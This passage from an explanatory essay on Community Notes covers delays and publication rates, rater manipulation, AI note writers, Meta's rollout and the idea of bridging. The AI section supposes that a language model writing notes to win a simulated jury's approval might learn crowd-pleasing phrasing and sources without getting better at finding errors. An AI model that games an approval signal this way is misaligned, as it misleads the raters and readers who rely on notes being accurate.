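Laprevotte cites three studies that estimate a drop of between 45% and 62% in reposts after a note appears. In one, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) combined data from similar posts without notes to estimate how each post would have spread without its note. People also delete their posts more often after a note appears, according to a 2026 study that Mohammadi and colleagues review. Deletion stops the false claim from spreading, but it also removes the correction, so people who saw the post earlier may never learn that it was wrong.

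Most notes appear late. Mohammadi and colleagues analyzed all 1,614,743 notes from the first four years, up to January 2025, and found that notes took an average of 26 hours to appear. ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, reports a median of more than 15 hours in its *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025). A 2024 study by Renault and colleagues found that posts had typically reached 80% of their audience by the time a note appeared. If a post has also collected 80% of its reposts by then, and the note halves the remaining reposts, the total number of reposts falls by only 10%.

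The delay comes from finding out which criticism people on different sides accept, not from a shortage of critics. Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied over 2.2 million posts and found that 99.3% of the misleading ones had received a debunking reply within two hours.

Most notes never appear. In the four-year data, 8.3% became public and 87.7% stayed at "Needs More Ratings". Of the posts with a proposed note, 13.55% ever had one displayed. The post with the most proposed notes, Donald Trump's mugshot from August 2023, drew 90, and none had passed. X published about 10.7% of notes written between November 2025 and August 2026.

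Many of these notes went unpublished because they had too few ratings. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that failed only the helpfulness threshold in a reconstruction of X's main model. About a third would have passed with more ratings like the ones they already had. Of the older notes in that third, 44% got no further ratings from qualified raters after their first day. Andreou and Sirivianos, discussed below, found the same problem in small language communities. Only 7.76% of notes in Greek became public, but the estimated share rose to 11.68%, slightly above the global rate, when they held the number of ratings constant.

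A published note can also have unwelcome effects. According to a study in the same review, replies to a post express 13.2% more anger and 16% more moral outrage after a note appears. X's feed still ranks posts higher if they are predicted to get replies, so a note might restore some of the reach that a post loses through fewer reposts. Small accounts often gain followers after receiving a note.

### Coordinated and strategic raters

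Because a note needs support from both sides, raters from the less represented side have extra influence. If Cal changed his rating of the second note to "helpful", its helpfulness would rise from 0.43 to 0.60. If Dee changed hers to "not helpful", it would fall from 0.43 to -0.07, a change about three times as large.

This makes it easier to block a note than to publish one. In Laprevotte's tests, one established account could suppress 24.4% of the notes it targeted under the current rules, while five accounts together could get only 4.0% of their targets published. In simulations by Truong and colleagues (2025), a coordinated group of 5–20% of raters could also suppress helpful notes.

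People have tried to get notes removed from X by organizing raters against them. Columbia Journalism Review reports that an account called Shadow of Ezra made an unsupported claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine. A note refuting it became public about three hours after being proposed. The account then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later the note stopped appearing publicly. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and one other. The timing suggests that the appeal worked, although other raters might have turned against the note anyway.

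A patient manipulator on Ann's side could instead rate notes the way Dee's side does, choosing notes they don't care about, until the software gives them a viewpoint near -1, like Dee's. Their approval of a note from Ann's side would then look like agreement across the divide. *Gaming Consensus* (2026), whose co-authors include Keith Coleman of X, studies coordinated manipulation of this kind. X and Meta add defenses against abuse and organized rating, but a disguised rater is hard to catch because an honest person can also agree with opponents on one subject and not on another.

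Proposed changes to the algorithm involve similar trade-offs. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that the model gives all raters equal influence on helpfulness once it has accounted for viewpoint, which slows agreement. They propose giving better raters more influence. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note if its ratings are at least as strong, on several measures, as those of five notes X has already published. On past data, this added 35,945 notes, and raters X chose at random found them nearly as helpful as the notes that only X's rules published (85.8% against 86.5%). The change also made it harder to suppress notes, but five colluding accounts could get 17.7% of their targets published, more than four times as many as before.

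### AI note writers

Automated writing began before X officially allowed it. One account, which seems to have been a program, wrote 33,186 notes in the first four years, about 2% of the total, mostly warning about cryptocurrency scams. Since July 2025, X has let outside developers connect AI writers to Community Notes, though people still do all the rating. In February 2026, X added Collaborative Notes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) examines this form of AI-assisted fact-checking.

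AI writers can produce notes quickly, but they don't add raters. Suppose they doubled the number of notes while the number of ratings stayed the same, so that a typical note got 10 ratings instead of 20. By Laprevotte's formula, the average excess a note needed to pass would rise from 0.58 to 0.76. Fewer notes could therefore be published, unless the new ones were much better.

Notes written by language models might be better than those written by people. Contributors rated "Supernotes", which a language model writes by combining the notes already proposed for a post, as more helpful than the best human-written notes. The system writes several versions and picks the one that a simulated jury of diverse raters is most likely to approve. But a program that writes to win approval may learn which phrases and sources please both sides without getting better at finding errors. Human raters would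 notice this only if they opened the links in the notes.

AI can also be used to criticize draft notes. In an experiment with more than 800 participants, people wrote better notes after receiving counterarguments to their drafts from a language model.

### Meta's version and the 2026 midterms

Meta announced in January 2025 that it would replace professional fact-checkers in the United States with a system like X's, and began testing it that spring. The early results resembled X's. Engadget's *Meta tests letting anyone rate Community Notes* reported that contributors had written over 15,000 notes and Meta had published 6% of them.

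By September 2026 Meta had reported more than 1.4 million contributors and 50,000 notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and said over 200 million Americans had seen a note in July. In *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, Mündges (2026) calculates that this is only 0.036 published notes per contributor, and says the figures are little evidence of effectiveness. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) found that notes on Instagram covered just 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked.

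Meta began tests in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America that month. According to Laprevotte, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, concluded in a March 2026 assessment that the system was too slow and too easy to manipulate to expand abroad. Meta's system is also harder for outsiders to check than X's, because Meta hasn't published its algorithm. YouTube and TikTok have tried similar features.

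The November 2026 midterms were the first nationwide US elections since Meta ended professional fact-checking in the country. Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks* that notes on Meta's platforms corrected politicians, but not all of the notes were fact checks. On X, a study released in October found that notes had failed to flag the vast majority of false claims about the election, including some that Elon Musk had promoted (eNCA, *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says*, 2026).

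### Two meanings of bridging

Ovadya and Thorburn count Community Notes among "bridging systems," which they see as a way to build understanding and trust between groups. They apply the idea to governance as well as to feeds. Polis, another bridging system, is a tool for public consultations that sorts participants into groups by their opinions and promotes statements that all the groups tend to support.

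*Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) applies bridging to counterspeech, speech that answers false or harmful speech. It argues that bridging lets users choose which answers to promote, so neither a government nor a company can skew the choice to serve its own interests. It also predicts that crowd-sourcing will keep pace with social media, but the delays on X make this doubtful.

In Community Notes, "bridging" means that raters with different viewpoints have approved the same note. Some rankers in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge instead relied on qualities in a post's text, such as curiosity or compassion. Software can detect those qualities without waiting for ratings, but their presence doesn't show whether opponents accept what the post says.

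A message's score on text features such as curiosity and compassion can easily differ from how helpful both sides find it. "Page four gives 1.2, not 12" is neither curious nor compassionate, yet both sides of Mara's town might rate it helpful. A warm, thoughtful message repeating the wrong figure would score well on text features, but the council's defenders would presumably reject it. Still, how a note is written affects whether people agree on it. Notes with emotional language get worse ratings on average, and a link to an outside source multiplies the odds of a helpful rating by 2.33, though a link to a politically biased source lowers them. Writers who want opponents' approval therefore have a reason to stay calm and show their evidence, which is a better incentive than a reply count gives them.

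### True corrections that one side rejects

Because a note needs support from both sides, a true correction can fail if one side dislikes it. In the simplified model above, if the two sides are equally large, the average rating has to reach 0.8. Even if everyone on one side finds a note helpful, at least 60% of the other side must agree. If 80% of the people who trust Mara's council found the decimal-point note helpful, but only 20% of those who distrust it did, its helpfulness would be 0.10 and it would stay hidden. If those shares were 95% and 70%, its helpfulness would be just over 0.42 and it would pass.

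Partisan rejection can keep accurate notes about elections hidden. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported that X never showed users 74% of the accurate notes the group examined about the 2024 US presidential election. That figure includes notes that too few people rated, so it overstates how often partisan rejection alone kept an accurate note hidden. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared Community Notes' viewpoint scores with outside measures of ideology in 13 countries and found that the system did too little about polarizing content around elections. Contributors also use notes to argue that a post needs no note, often starting them with "NNN" for "note not needed".

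Raters may be divided by more than left and right. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings and gave each rater and note two viewpoint scores instead of one. The first score separated left from right. The second was largely independent of the first, and they interpret it as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Adding it improved predictions of ratings not used to fit the model. Twitter had tried a second score in 2022 but left it out because it added little with the small dataset available then.

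Andreou and Sirivianos then looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right. X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little division on the second scale, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. A lack of ratings can't easily explain this gap. Mara's neighbors would be divided in much the same way, since they disagree about whether to trust the council and not necessarily about which party to vote for.

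Adding a second viewpoint scale to the model wouldn't by itself get these notes shown, because their helpfulness scores were low with either one scale or two. Some may have been poor notes. For the rest, X would have to decide whether agreement between left and right is enough when people who trust institutions and people who don't still disagree. If X required agreement on both scales, even fewer corrections about vaccines or official statistics might appear.

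The objection doesn't hold for every unwelcome correction. A 2025 study found that posts by Republicans were more likely to get notes than posts by Democrats, so the system doesn't simply balance corrections between the parties. In Twitter's surveys, notes also changed the minds of people in both parties. The notes that appear are usually accurate, at least on COVID-19 vaccines, the subject where experts have checked them most closely. Medical professionals judged 98% of a sample of those notes to be accurate.

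X could publish more of the true but unpopular notes by lowering its threshold, but ISD warns that people might then trust the notes less. Leaving them hidden may also mislead readers. In an earlier experiment with headlines, warnings on some false stories made the false stories without warnings seem more accurate. Readers who get used to seeing notes may similarly assume that nobody found anything wrong with a post that has none, even when the raters just couldn't agree on a note.
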